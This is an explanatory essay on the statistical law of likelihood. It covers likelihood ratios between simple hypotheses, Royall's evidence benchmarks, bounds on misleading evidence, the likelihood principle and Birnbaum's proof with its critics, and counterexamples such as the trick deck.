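# The law of likelihood: statistical evidence between simple hypotheses, and the problem of composite ones

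## What does the law of likelihood say?

The law of likelihood is the principle in the foundations of statistics that an observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if the first made the observation more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in 1965. The biostatistician Richard Royall gave it its best-known wording and, in a 1997 book, built an approach to data analysis on it.

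People who take the law as the basis of statistics are called likelihoodists, and they are few. Most statisticians are frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, or Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as data come in. Both groups routinely compute likelihoods, but likelihoodists hold that a ratio of likelihoods measures evidence by itself, without an error rate or a prior probability. Their tools are still niche. No major commercial statistics package provided these ratios when *Log Likelihood Ratios for Common Statistical Tests Using the likelihoodR Package* (Cahusac, 2023) described free software for computing them.

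### Models, hypotheses and likelihoods

A statistical model is a collection of probability distributions, and we assume that one of them generated the data. In the usual model of coin tossing, the tosses are independent and each has the same chance, θ, of landing heads. θ is the model's parameter, and each value of θ between 0 and 1 specifies one distribution in the collection.

"The coin is fair" (θ = 0.5) is a simple hypothesis because it fixes the whole distribution, so every possible run of tosses has a definite probability. "The coin is biased towards tails" (θ < 0.5) is a composite hypothesis because it only restricts the distribution to a set. Suppose ten tosses give two heads. That count has a probability of 4.4% if θ is 0.5, 30% if θ is 0.2 and 19% if θ is 0.1. It has no definite probability under "θ < 0.5", because the hypothesis doesn't specify how much weight each value should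 get. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, shows that the same problem arises with only two values, using the hypothesis "θ = 0.1 or θ = 0.2". The law in its standard form therefore covers only simple hypotheses, which is awkward because "does the drug help at all?" is a composite question.

Now take some medical data. Seventeen patients receive a treatment and nine of them improve, an example that Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, uses to teach the subject. The model is the coin model again, with θ as the chance that a patient improves. Any particular sequence of nine successes and eight failures then has the probability

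θ⁹(1 − θ)⁸.

We can read this kind of formula in two ways. Before the trial, we can hold θ fixed and consider the probabilities of the possible results, which add up to 1. After the trial, the result is fixed and we can let θ vary. Read the second way, the formula is the likelihood function. It is highest at θ = 9/17, about 0.53, and falls on both sides.

The likelihood function is not a probability distribution over values of θ, because the area under the curve from 0 to 1 is about two millionths rather than 1. Rescaling the curve to have an area of 1 would not turn it into anyone's degrees of belief. The height of the curve has no meaning by itself. Someone who recorded only the number of successes, and not their order, would multiply the formula by 24,310, the number of orders in which nine successes can fall among 17 patients. The multiplier is the same for every value of θ, so when two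 values are compared, it cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods. Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, allowed for such multipliers by defining the likelihood as a function of the parameters that is proportional to the probability of the sample.

### The two parts of the law

Suppose that hypothesis A gives the observation x the probability p_A(x), and hypothesis B gives it the probability p_B(x). In the form that Royall used and Rohde adopts as an axiom, the law has a part about direction and a part about strength:

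- The observation x is evidence supporting A over B if and only if p_A(x) is greater than p_B(x).
- How strong the evidence is depends on how many times more probable x is under A than under B. This number, p_A(x)/p_B(x), is the likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 means that the observation favours neither hypothesis. For the 17 patients, the ratio for θ = 0.5 over θ = 0.2 is 0.5¹⁷ divided by 0.2⁹ × 0.8⁸, or about 89. So the trial strongly supports a success rate of one half over one of one fifth.

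Royall's standard illustration is a diagnostic test that comes out positive for 95% of people who have a certain disease and for 2% of people who do not. "Has the disease" and "does not have the disease" are both simple hypotheses, because each fixes the probability of a positive result. If a patient tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 in favour of disease. A negative result would favour the absence of disease by a ratio of 0.98/0.05, or about 20.

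Royall argued that the question of what the doctor should conclude from the positive result is really three questions, and that much confusion in statistics comes from treating them as one.

What the doctor should now believe depends on the probability of disease before the test as well as on the likelihood ratio of 47.5. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on disease after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a positive result raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:21, which is a probability of about 4.5%. Rohde calculates that a positive result leaves disease less likely than not whenever the probability beforehand was under 2.06%.

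Another question is what the doctor should do. Even the updated probability is not enough to answer it, because the doctor also has to weigh the harm of treating a healthy person against the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. At odds of 1 to 21, treatment is the better choice if leaving a sick person untreated is more than about 21 times as harmful as treating a healthy one, which could easily be true of a cheap pill for a lethal disease.

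The remaining question is how to interpret the result as evidence about whether the patient has the disease. The answer does not depend on prior odds or harms. The result is evidence for disease over no disease, with strength 47.5, whether the doctor works in a clinic full of sick people or screens healthy volunteers. It would be a plain mistake to read the result as evidence that the patient is healthy on the ground that the patient probably is healthy. Royall called that reading "simply and unequivocally wrong" in a 2004 passage that *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) reproduces while attacking his position.

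So a doctor can consistently hold that this patient probably does not have the disease, that the patient should have the treatment, and that the test result is strong evidence of disease. The law of likelihood addresses only the last of these. Critics who say the law endorses silly beliefs or actions often overlook this, although it is fair to ask how useful a measure of evidence is if it doesn't determine what to believe or what to do.

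### Support is always for one hypothesis over another

The law does not apply to a single hypothesis. Under it, "the data support A" is incomplete in the same way as "Leeds is further north", because both need something to compare with. A low probability of the data under a hypothesis is also not, by itself, evidence against that hypothesis. The exact sequence of 17 outcomes has a probability of about one in 131,000 under θ = 0.5, but every other value of θ gives it a tiny probability too.

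Under the law of likelihood, data can favour A over B while making both less probable. Royall made this point with three hypotheses, and the 17 patients give a similar example. Suppose the success rate must be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each starts with a probability of one third. Nine successes in 17 favour 0.8 over 0.2 by a ratio of exactly 4, because the two likelihoods differ only in that one has an extra factor of 0.8 where the other has 0.2. But after the trial, the probability of 0.8 has dropped from 33% to about 4% and that of 0.2 to about 1%, while the probability of 0.5 has risen to about 95%.

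Both statements are correct. The trial is evidence for 0.8 over 0.2, but reporting it as "evidence for 0.8" would badly mislead readers. Reporting the whole likelihood function, or at least naming the rival hypothesis in every comparison, avoids this problem.

### How strong is a ratio of 8?

A ratio of 47.5 sounds like a lot, but some reference point would help. Royall's comes from an urn. One urn contains only white balls, and another contains half white and half red. Someone picks an urn out of sight and draws balls from it, replacing each ball before the next draw. Every white ball has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so each one multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, and five give 32. (A single red ball would end the matter, since the first urn has none.)

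These two figures are the usual benchmarks. Rohde calls 8 "moderately strong" evidence and 32 "strong". Any other ratio can be compared with them by working out how many white balls in a row would give the same ratio, which is its logarithm to base 2. The positive test result is equivalent to between five and six white balls. The trial's support for 0.5 over 0.2 is equivalent to between six and seven, and its support for 0.8 over 0.2 is equivalent to two.

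Other writers take the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio and call it the support. Support from independent studies of the same two hypotheses can be added, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On Cahusac's verbal scale, a support of 2 is moderate, 3 is strong and 4 is extremely strong, which correspond to ratios of about 7, 20 and 55. Royall's 32 falls between Cahusac's top two grades. The mismatch matters little, because the words are conventions. The urn example gives a feel for the size of a ratio, but it doesn't determine which adjective to use for a ratio of 8.

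Rohde compares the likelihood ratio to a unit of heat. One British thermal unit warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, whichever heater produced it. Likewise, a likelihood ratio of 5 multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by 5, whatever the hypotheses are about and whatever the odds were. The comparison gives the ratio a fixed meaning for anyone willing to assign prior odds. Someone who declines to assign them, as many likelihoodists do in scientific work, can say only how the ratio would change the odds if they had been assigned.

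The same benchmarks can summarize a whole likelihood function. A likelihood interval, or support interval, contains every parameter value whose likelihood is at least 1/k of the maximum. For nine successes in 17, the interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.76 with k = 8, and from about 0.23 to 0.81 with k = 32. If a value lies inside the k = 8 interval, no other value of θ is better supported by a factor of more than 8. The value 0.2 lies outside both intervals because the maximum likelihood is about 91 times its likelihood. For 0.8 the ratio is 23, so it lies outside the k = 8 interval but inside the k = 32 interval.

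Cahusac notes that the interval for a support of 2, where k is about 7.4, is often numerically close to a frequentist 95% confidence interval, but the two mean different things. The 95% is how often the confidence procedure would capture the true value over many repetitions. The likelihood interval contains each individual value of θ whose likelihood on these data is at least 1/k of the maximum. It doesn't show that the data support "θ is between 0.29 and 0.76" over "θ is somewhere else", because those hypotheses are composite and the interval is based only on comparisons between single points.

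### Measurements on a continuous scale

With continuous data, such as a weight or a voltage, every exact value has probability zero, so the ratio of probabilities is undefined. The law uses the ratio of probability densities instead. This works because real instruments round. A reading of 1.5 means roughly "between 1.45 and 1.55", and the probability of that interval is approximately the density at 1.5 times the interval's width. The width is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the ratio.

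For example, suppose an instrument has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 volt, and it reads 1.5 volts. The densities favour a true value of 2 volts over a true value of 0 by a ratio of e, about 2.7, which is not much more than the ratio from drawing one white ball. Switching to millivolts would rescale both densities by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

### From Fisher to Royall

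The reasoning behind the law is much older than its name. Hacking (1972), reviewing a book by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, traces it to Daniel Bernoulli in 1777 and illustrates it with two archers, a master and a novice. If one of them has shot a cluster of arrows around the bullseye, we favour the master, because such a cluster is far more probable when the master is shooting. Leonhard Euler objected that this advice was metaphysics, not mathematics. Hacking agrees on this point, because choosing a basic concept for inference is a philosophical choice, for frequentists and Bayesians too.

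According to Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, the statistician R. A. Fisher defined "likelihood" in 1921 to clear up his own earlier talk of "inverse probability", and first called his method of estimation "maximum likelihood" in 1922. That method picks the parameter value with the highest likelihood, and frequentists can justify it by its long-run performance. The law of likelihood is instead a claim about evidence. Fisher came close to it in 1925, when he described likelihood as suitable for "measuring our order of preference among different possible populations", but Hacking judges that he never made up his mind. George Barnard went further in 1949. According to his later summary in *The Logic of Statistical Inference* (Barnard, 1972), he started from weak assumptions about how plausible results and hypotheses are relative to each other,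 and derived a numerical measure for simple hypotheses. This measure was the likelihood multiplied by a factor specific to the hypothesis, which could be read as how acceptable the hypothesis was before the data.

Hacking's *Logic of Statistical Inference* followed in 1965, and the law he stated there differs slightly from the one that now carries his name. He wanted to connect frequencies with support, using one rule for two kinds of guess. The first kind is about a future outcome. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the guess that the next toss will be heads is better supported than the guess that it will be tails. The second kind opens his chapter *The law of likelihood*, where a scholar finds a grammatical blunder in a manuscript fragment of Cicero. Such blunders are rare in classical authors and common among medieval copyists, so the scholar guesses that the fragment is unreliable.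 To cover both, Hacking applied the law to propositions he called joint, each combining a hypothesis about chances with an outcome. *St. Augustine's question* (2022) quotes a short version of his law: of two such propositions consistent with the data, "the better supported is that with the greater likelihood". Royall's wording covers the scholar's guess but not the guess about the next toss, since it starts from an observation already made.

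The more important difference is that Hacking's law identifies which hypothesis the data support more, but not by how much. In a chapter summary in *Logic of Statistical Inference*, Hacking describes the law as relying on "mere comparisons of support", and four chapters later he remarks that he still has no way to measure the degree to which data support a hypothesis. He gets one by adding another principle. Royall put the measure into the law itself, and in the 2004 passage quoted in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* he credited the rule to Hacking.

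Edwards's position lies between theirs. His book *Likelihood* (1972), the first systematic treatise in favor of the approach, used the logarithm of the ratio as a numerical measure of support. He told scientists that they would learn what the numbers meant by using them, as a visitor used to Fahrenheit learns what 30 degrees Celsius feels like. Hacking's review was mostly friendly, but he knew of "no compelling argument" that a given ratio means the same amount of evidence in two unrelated problems, and he accused Edwards of taking this on faith. That seems unfair to Edwards, who, as Vieland points out, expressly declined to make "an absolute comparison of different hypotheses on different data". The charge fits Royall much better. Vieland knows of nobody else who argues that a ratio of 20 is the same strength of evidence in every problem, and she thinks his arguments fail. One can therefore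 accept the first part of the law and still doubt the second.

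## What supports the law when both hypotheses are simple?

Nobody has derived the law of likelihood from premises that all statisticians accept. Royall and other supporters defend it with several arguments. Some concern only which hypothesis the data favour, and others concern whether a ratio is the right measure of how strongly the data favour it.

### From certain predictions to probable ones

Suppose that hypothesis A implies that an event will happen and hypothesis B implies that it won't. If the event happens, it refutes B, and nobody disputes that it supports A over B. If B instead gave the event a 1% chance, the event would no longer refute B, but it would be very odd if it also stopped supporting A over B. The same goes if A gives the event a 99% chance instead of 100%. Royall presented the law as an extension of this reasoning to all the cases in between.

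The argument makes the direction of the law plausible, but it gives much less support to the ratio, because other measures agree with the ratio in these cases. For example, the difference between the two probabilities is also positive whenever A made the event more probable. But the difference depends on whether we record the order of the outcomes, which provides no information about θ once we know the count. For nine successes in 17 patients, the difference between the probabilities under θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2 is 0.0000075 if we record the order and 0.18 if we record only the count. The ratio is 89 either way. This is a good reason to prefer the ratio to the difference, but not to the square of the ratio, which also stays the same.

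### The effect on the odds

As with the disease test, the likelihood ratio is the factor by which an observation changes the odds, whatever they were before. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of A after the observation x as P(x|A)P(A)/P(x), and P(x) cancels when we divide by the same formula for B. Someone who thought θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2 equally probable before the trial should now hold odds of 89 to 1 in favor of 0.5. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against 0.5 should now be at about 11 to 1 against it.

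This is the best argument for the second part of the law, since it gives the ratio a definite role. But it measures evidence by the change in the odds, and a Bayesian could instead use the change in probability. On that measure, the trial raised the first person's probability for 0.5 by 49 percentage points and the second person's by only 8. The change in the odds is the better choice for anyone who wants a measure that people with different priors can share, but Bayes's theorem doesn't require that choice. The argument also doesn't apply for a frequentist who thinks that "θ = 0.5" has no probability, because there are then no odds for the ratio to multiply.

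### Misleading evidence is rare

Frequentists want to know how often a method would mislead them. Under the law of likelihood, even a large likelihood ratio sometimes favours a false hypothesis over a true one. Royall called this misleading evidence, and there is a simple limit on how often it can occur.

Suppose that B is true and A is false. Collect all the outcomes that would favour A by a ratio of k or more. For each of them, p_A(x) is at least k times p_B(x), so p_B(x) is at most p_A(x)/k. Now add up over the whole collection. The total of the p_B(x) is the probability of getting misleading evidence of that strength. It is at most 1/k times the total of the p_A(x), and that total cannot exceed 1 because it is a probability too. Hence

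P_B(p_A(x)/p_B(x) ≥ k) ≤ 1/k.

So the probability of a likelihood ratio of 8 or more for a false hypothesis over the true one is at most 12.5%, and for a ratio of 32 or more it is at most 3.125%. The proof makes no assumption about the sample size or the shape of the distributions. It requires A and B to be simple hypotheses chosen before seeing the data, and the bound does not generally hold for composite hypotheses.

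The true probability is often much lower. If the success rate is really 0.2, a 17-patient trial favours 0.5 by a factor of 8 or more only if at least eight patients improve, which has a probability of 1.1%. If the rate is really 0.5, the trial favours 0.2 by that much only if four or fewer improve, which has a probability of 2.5%.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, put the same bound in terms of betting. A ticket costs one dollar and pays p_A(x)/p_B(x) dollars if the outcome is x. If B is true, the average payoff is the sum of p_B(x) × p_A(x)/p_B(x) over all outcomes, which is the sum of the p_A(x), or one dollar, so the buyer can't expect a profit. Because the payoff is never negative, the probability that the ticket pays k dollars or more is then at most 1/k.

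Betting also makes it easier to see what happens when a researcher checks the ratio after every patient. This amounts to putting the whole payoff into a new ticket each time, and no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable. The probability that the ratio for a false hypothesis over the true one ever reaches k is still at most 1/k, however long sampling goes on. Jean Ville proved a general version of this in 1939, and Herbert Robbins brought it into statistics around 1970. A direct proof adds one step to the earlier one, which is to group the possible histories by the patient at which the ratio first reaches k. Within each group, the probability under B is at most 1/k times the probability under A. The groups don't overlap, so their probabilities under A add up to at most 1, and the total under B is therefore at most 1/k.

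*On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) discusses a researcher who takes measurements from a normal distribution until their average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Even if the true mean is zero, the researcher is certain to reach that threshold eventually, but has at most a one in eight chance of ever getting a likelihood ratio of 8 favoring any particular false mean over zero.

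For normal measurements with a fixed sample size, Royall showed in 2000 that misleading evidence is much rarer than the general bound allows. Suppose that the means under A and B are c standard errors apart and that B is true. The natural logarithm of the ratio for A over B then has a normal distribution with mean −c²/2 and standard deviation c. The probability that the ratio is at least k is therefore

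Φ(−c/2 − (ln k)/c),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This probability is tiny if the hypotheses are very close together, because the data can hardly separate them, and tiny again if they are far apart, because the data then point clearly to the truth. It peaks in between, at c = √(2 ln k), where it equals Φ(−√(2 ln k)). For k = 8 the peak is about 0.021, and it occurs when the means are about two standard errors apart. For k = 32 the peak is about 0.004. Royall found that about the same maximum applies in large samples for many other models.

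These lower figures don't hold under optional stopping. If the means are close together relative to the spread of a single measurement, a researcher willing to sample indefinitely has a probability close to the full 12.5% of getting a misleading ratio of 8.

Misleading evidence also tends not to last. In the drug trial, each success multiplies the ratio for 0.5 over 0.2 by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the true rate is 0.5, successes and failures are about equally common, so the ratio grows by a factor of about √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per patient. After 100 patients, it is typically around five billion.

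The same thing happens with any two distinct simple hypotheses when one is true and the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per observation. If B is true, the ratio for A over B from a single observation averages at most 1, as the betting argument showed. The average of the logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average, which is at most 0, so each observation lowers the log ratio on average. By the law of large numbers, the log ratio eventually falls below any limit, and the ratio in favour of B grows without bound. If neither hypothesis is true, the ratio usually comes to favour the one whose distribution is closer to the true one. For example, if the true rate were 0.4, the ratio would increasingly favour 0.5 over 0.2.

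These results should reassure people who distrust priors, but they don't show that the likelihood ratio measures evidence, because other quantities also satisfy the 1/k bound. If the null hypothesis is true, 1 divided by a valid p-value is at least k no more than one time in k, at least when the sample size is fixed. A measure that always equals 1 also satisfies the bound, because it never favors either hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues explain that the likelihood ratio stands out because it satisfies the bound and also grows quickly when A is true. Among all tickets that are fair if B is true, the one that pays the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm of the payoff if A is true.

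The bound also applies only to the probability of misleading evidence before the data come in. Once a ratio of 8 has been observed, the chance that it is misleading can be more than one in eight, because that chance depends on the prior odds, as it did for the patient with the positive test and the rare disease.

### The best test uses the same ratio

The likelihood ratio is also central to frequentist testing. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how to choose between two simple hypotheses, A and B, while limiting how often one rejects B when it is true. Their answer was to reject B when the likelihood ratio for A over B is above a cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false rejections is better at detecting A.

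So likelihoodists and frequentists rank the possible outcomes in the same order but use different cutoffs. Under the law of likelihood, the data favour A whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. In a Neyman–Pearson test, the cutoff depends on the permitted error rate and can be far below 1.

Royall illustrated this with 30 trials and two hypotheses, θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio for 3/4 over 1/4 by 3, and each failure divides it by 3. The best test of θ = 1/4 at the 5% level rejects it after 12 or more successes, which has a probability of 5.07% if θ is 1/4. With exactly 12 successes and 18 failures, the ratio is 3¹²/3¹⁸, or 1/729. The test then rejects θ = 1/4 in favour of θ = 3/4, although the data favour θ = 1/4 by 729 to 1. This result would be absurd as a reading of the evidence, since 12 out of 30 is 40%, which is much closer to 25% than to 75%.

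The test is working as designed. It allows a 5% probability of rejecting θ = 1/4 when it is true, and within that limit it minimizes the probability of the other error, keeping θ = 1/4 when θ is 3/4, which is about one in 100,000. A researcher who instead minimized the sum of the two error probabilities would reject θ = 1/4 only after 16 or more successes, which is exactly when the data favour 3/4. The two errors would then have probabilities of about 0.08% and 0.27%.

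Gandenberger points out in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* that Neyman and Pearson presented their tests as decision rules with good long-run performance, not as assessments of evidence. Royall's example is therefore an objection to treating "rejected at the 5% level" as a statement about the evidence, as many scientists do. The lemma itself gives the law only modest support. It shows that the likelihood ratio contains everything needed for the best choice between two simple hypotheses, but it doesn't give a ratio of 8 any particular meaning.

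### The likelihood principle

People often confuse the law with the likelihood principle, under which two observations are equivalent as evidence about a parameter if they yield proportional likelihood functions. The law instead specifies which hypothesis the evidence favours and by how much.

Suppose two researchers each toss a coin 20 times and get six heads. One planned to make 20 tosses, and the other planned to stop at the sixth head, which came on toss 20. In the first design, any 6 of the 20 tosses could have been the heads, so the probability of the result is 38,760 × θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁴. In the second, the last toss has to be a head and the other five heads can fall anywhere among the first 19 tosses, so the probability is 11,628 × θ⁶(1 − θ)¹⁴. The two likelihood functions are proportional, so under the likelihood principle the researchers have the same evidence about the coin. The law also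 measures the strength of that evidence, which favours θ = 0.3 over θ = 0.5 by a ratio of about 5.2.

A significance test of whether the coin is fair, against the alternative that it is biased towards tails, gives different p-values for the two results. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the number of tosses is fixed at 20, that is the probability of six heads or fewer, which is 5.8%. If the researcher tosses until the sixth head, it is the probability of needing 20 tosses or more, which is 3.2%. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, although both researchers saw six heads and 14 tails.

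Likelihoodists consider this a defect of p-values, because a researcher's private plans can't change how the coin landed. Many frequentists reply that plans can matter a great deal, citing the researcher who keeps sampling until the average looks significant. According to Mayo, the statistician David Cox thought that this example, used as a test of whether the mean is zero, was enough to refute the principle.

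### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum made frequentists uncomfortable by publishing a proof that derived the likelihood principle from two other principles that many of them accepted.

Under the weak conditionality principle, when a coin flip decides which of two experiments to run, the result provides the same evidence as if the researcher had run that experiment without flipping a coin. In Gandenberger's example, a laboratory has two precise thermometers and a poor one. John owns one of the precise ones, and you win the use of the other in a coin toss. You both get the same reading from identical samples. It would be bizarre for John to insist that your result is weaker evidence because you might have ended up with the poor thermometer.

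Under the sufficiency principle, two outcomes of the same experiment are equivalent as evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if, once we know its value, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the parameter θ. For example, the number of heads in a fixed number of tosses is sufficient because the order of the tosses gives no further information about θ.

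The example of the two coin researchers shows how the proof works. The proof uses a combined experiment in which a fair coin flip chooses between their two designs.

1. Suppose we learn that this experiment ended with six heads in 20 tosses but not which design was used. The probability that it was the fixed-number design is 38,760/(38,760 + 11,628), or 10/13, whatever θ is. The identity of the design therefore tells us nothing about θ, and by the sufficiency principle the two outcomes of the combined experiment are equivalent.
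2. By the weak conditionality principle, each of these outcomes is equivalent to the same result from its own design, run without the coin flip.
3. So six heads in 20 tosses is the same evidence under both designs.

The same steps work for any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions, which gives the full likelihood principle. P-values can differ when the evidence is the same, so they do not measure evidence.

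Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist methods, argues that the proof fails. She reads conditionality as an instruction to assess the result using only the experiment that took place, so a frequentist who follows it reports a p-value of 5.8% for one design and 3.2% for the other. She thinks the step that uses sufficiency requires averaging over both designs, which gives about 4.5% in either case. Nobody can do both at once, so on her account the proof either contradicts itself or assumes its conclusion. A frequentist can accept both principles and still report different p-values.

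Several replies argue that Mayo misstates Birnbaum's principles. Dawid (2014), in his *Discussion* of her article, calls her target a straw man because Birnbaum's conditionality principle claimed that two results are equivalent and gave no instruction about how to analyse them. Gandenberger adds that likelihoodists and Bayesians satisfy both of Birnbaum's principles without averaging over anything, so the principles can't contradict each other. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, agree that the likelihood principle does not follow from the principles as Mayo defines them, but say that it does follow from Birnbaum's. I think this shows that Birnbaum's proof is valid. Frequentists can still accept the instruction and reject the equivalence, and Birnbaum later blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation" for "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

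The statistician Michael Evans raises a different problem. In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (Evans, 2013), he treats each principle as a list of pairs of results that count as equivalent. The pair of coin results appears on neither list. Birnbaum connects them through a chain of intermediate steps, and Evans argues that accepting each link does not commit anyone to accepting the whole chain. His reason is an example with two possible values of θ and four outcomes, each consisting of two numbers:

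| | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Neither number is informative about θ on its own. The first is 1 with probability 1/3 under both hypotheses, and the second is 1 with probability 1/2 under both. A stronger form of conditionality allows a statistician to treat any such number as a coin flip that chose the experiment. Suppose the outcome is (1,1), for which the best guess is θ = 1. When θ is 1, this way of guessing is right half the time if we treat the first number as the coin flip, but only a third of the time if we treat the second as the coin flip. Applying the principle to each number in turn would commit us to calling the two analyses equivalent, and Evans doubts that a frequentist would agree.

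The likelihood ratio for θ = 1 over θ = 2 is exactly 2 in both analyses, so a likelihoodist sees no problem. Peña and Berger also argue that if "equivalent" means that two results carry the same evidence, equivalences can be safely chained, just as two people who are each as tall as a third are as tall as each other. They add that Birnbaum needed only the weak form of conditionality, with a real coin flip, which does not justify the steps in the table. These replies seem good, but Evans's example shows why a frequentist might refuse to treat conditionality as a statement about sameness of evidence. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes a modified conditionality principle that avoids the problem and does not lead to the likelihood principle.

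Gandenberger's new proof is meant to answer two older objections to Birnbaum's argument. James Durbin proposed restricting conditionality in 1970, and John Kalbfleisch proposed restricting sufficiency in 1975. Either restriction blocks the argument. Gandenberger drops sufficiency and extends conditionality to any random choice between experiments. His other premise is that it makes no difference whether a process happens in one stage or two, as long as every outcome keeps the same probabilities. For example, if half of a spinner is red, one could replace a single spin with a coin flip followed by a spin on either the red half or the rest.

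He argues that any outcome x is equivalent to a plain "yes" in a yes-or-no experiment where "yes" has the same probability as x for every θ. He imagines an experiment whose outcomes form a grid. The top row and the left column each have probability 1/2 whatever θ is, and they meet in a corner cell. If we choose the row first, the experiment is a coin flip that may lead to the original experiment, and the corner cell corresponds to x. If we choose the column first, the coin flip may lead to the yes-or-no experiment, and the corner cell corresponds to "yes". Since x and "yes" correspond to the same cell, they are equivalent. If another outcome y has a likelihood function proportional to that of x, a similar grid with adjusted probabilities connects y to the same "yes", and therefore to x.

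Gandenberger's proof avoids Durbin's and Kalbfleisch's objections except in some special cases. But it divides a single experiment in two different ways, by row and by column, and Evans objected to the same thing in his table. Anyone who accepts Evans's objection will probably reject Gandenberger's premises too.

People who accept either proof can still use frequentist methods. Gandenberger stresses that the likelihood principle rules out p-values only as measures of evidence. They can still use a test for its long-run error rates, or as an easily computed approximation to a Bayesian analysis.

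Mayo recounts that Birnbaum turned against the general principle because it did not control the probability of being misled. He kept it only for comparisons between simple hypotheses chosen in advance, where the 1/k bound limits that probability.

### From the principle to the law

The likelihood principle does not entail the law of likelihood. Suppose a statistician holds that data support whichever hypothesis made them less probable. She gives the same verdict on any two observations with proportional likelihood functions, so she never violates the principle. But she favors the wrong hypothesis whenever the two probabilities differ.

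Gandenberger (2015), in *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications for the Philosophy of Scientific Method*, calls the law a "near-corollary" of the likelihood principle. With only two hypotheses, the likelihood function is just a ratio once we ignore constant factors, so the principle implies that the strength of evidence between them depends only on that ratio. The principle doesn't imply that a higher ratio means stronger support, or that the strengths of independent pieces of evidence add up. If we assume both, the measure has to be the logarithm of the ratio, up to a choice of unit. These assumptions are reasonable but need their own defence, which the arguments from certain predictions and from Bayes's theorem partly supply.

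Unlike the likelihood principle, the law requires a comparison of two hypotheses to ignore any third. In the example with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, nine successes in 17 favour 0.8 over 0.2 by a ratio of 4. Someone might think that this overstates the support for 0.8, because 0.5 fits so much better than either. The likelihood principle permits that view, since it allows the comparison to depend on the whole likelihood function, but the law rules it out.

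The law does not entail the likelihood principle either. A statistician could agree that both coin researchers have a likelihood ratio of 5.2 for θ = 0.3 over θ = 0.5 and still believe that the stopping rule is also part of the evidence. To rule this out, one has to add that the likelihood ratios are all the evidence there is. Hacking had moved a long way from that position by 1972. He wrote that there were "increasingly rare days" when he would even rank hypotheses by their likelihoods, and that he could not take the log-likelihood as an objective measure of anything. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’ or ‘determinist’ hypothesis* (2015) reproduces the passage.

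## Do the counterexamples refute the law for simple hypotheses?

Hacking lost faith in the law partly because it can favour hypotheses that nobody should believe. Royall included one such case in his own book.

### The trick deck

Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the top one, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 with a normal deck and 1 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, so the likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick deck, well above the usual benchmark for strong evidence. Any other card would have given the same ratio in favour of a trick deck made up of 52 copies of that card.

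Royall admitted that this "seems unfair" (quoted in Mayo 2018, *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*), but he accepted the result. He argued that if we still think the deck is normal, it is because the evidence was too weak to overcome the trick deck's initial improbability, not because the card was weak evidence for the trick deck over the normal one. He added that support for one trick deck over a normal deck is not by itself evidence against the normal deck.

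A Bayesian calculation makes his reply more convincing. Suppose that before the draw we give a 1% probability to a trick deck, divided equally among the 52 possible kinds. After we draw the ace of diamonds, the probability of the all-aces-of-diamonds deck rises from about 0.02% to 1%, and the probability of each of the other 51 trick decks drops to zero. The probability of the normal deck stays at exactly 99%. The odds of the all-aces-of-diamonds deck against the normal deck rose by a factor of 52, as the law implies, but we learned only which trick deck it would be if it is one, not whether the deck is normal.

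So the ratio of 52 is correct, but it is easy to misread as a case against the normal deck. That reading leaves out the 51 other trick decks that the same card eliminated. If the deck is normal and we put the card back and shuffle, a second draw would show a different card 51 times out of 52 and rule out the remaining trick deck.

### A measurement with no error

A similar problem arises with the normal distribution, one of the most common statistical models. Suppose we have a single reading x and know neither the mean nor the variance. A mean of x fits best, and with that mean the density at x grows without limit as the variance shrinks towards zero. The law therefore favours a mean of x and zero variance over any other hypothesis. Hacking called this "monstrous" in his 1972 review of Edwards, which *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes. He added that assuming a minimum variance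 doesn't help, because the best-supported variance is then that minimum.

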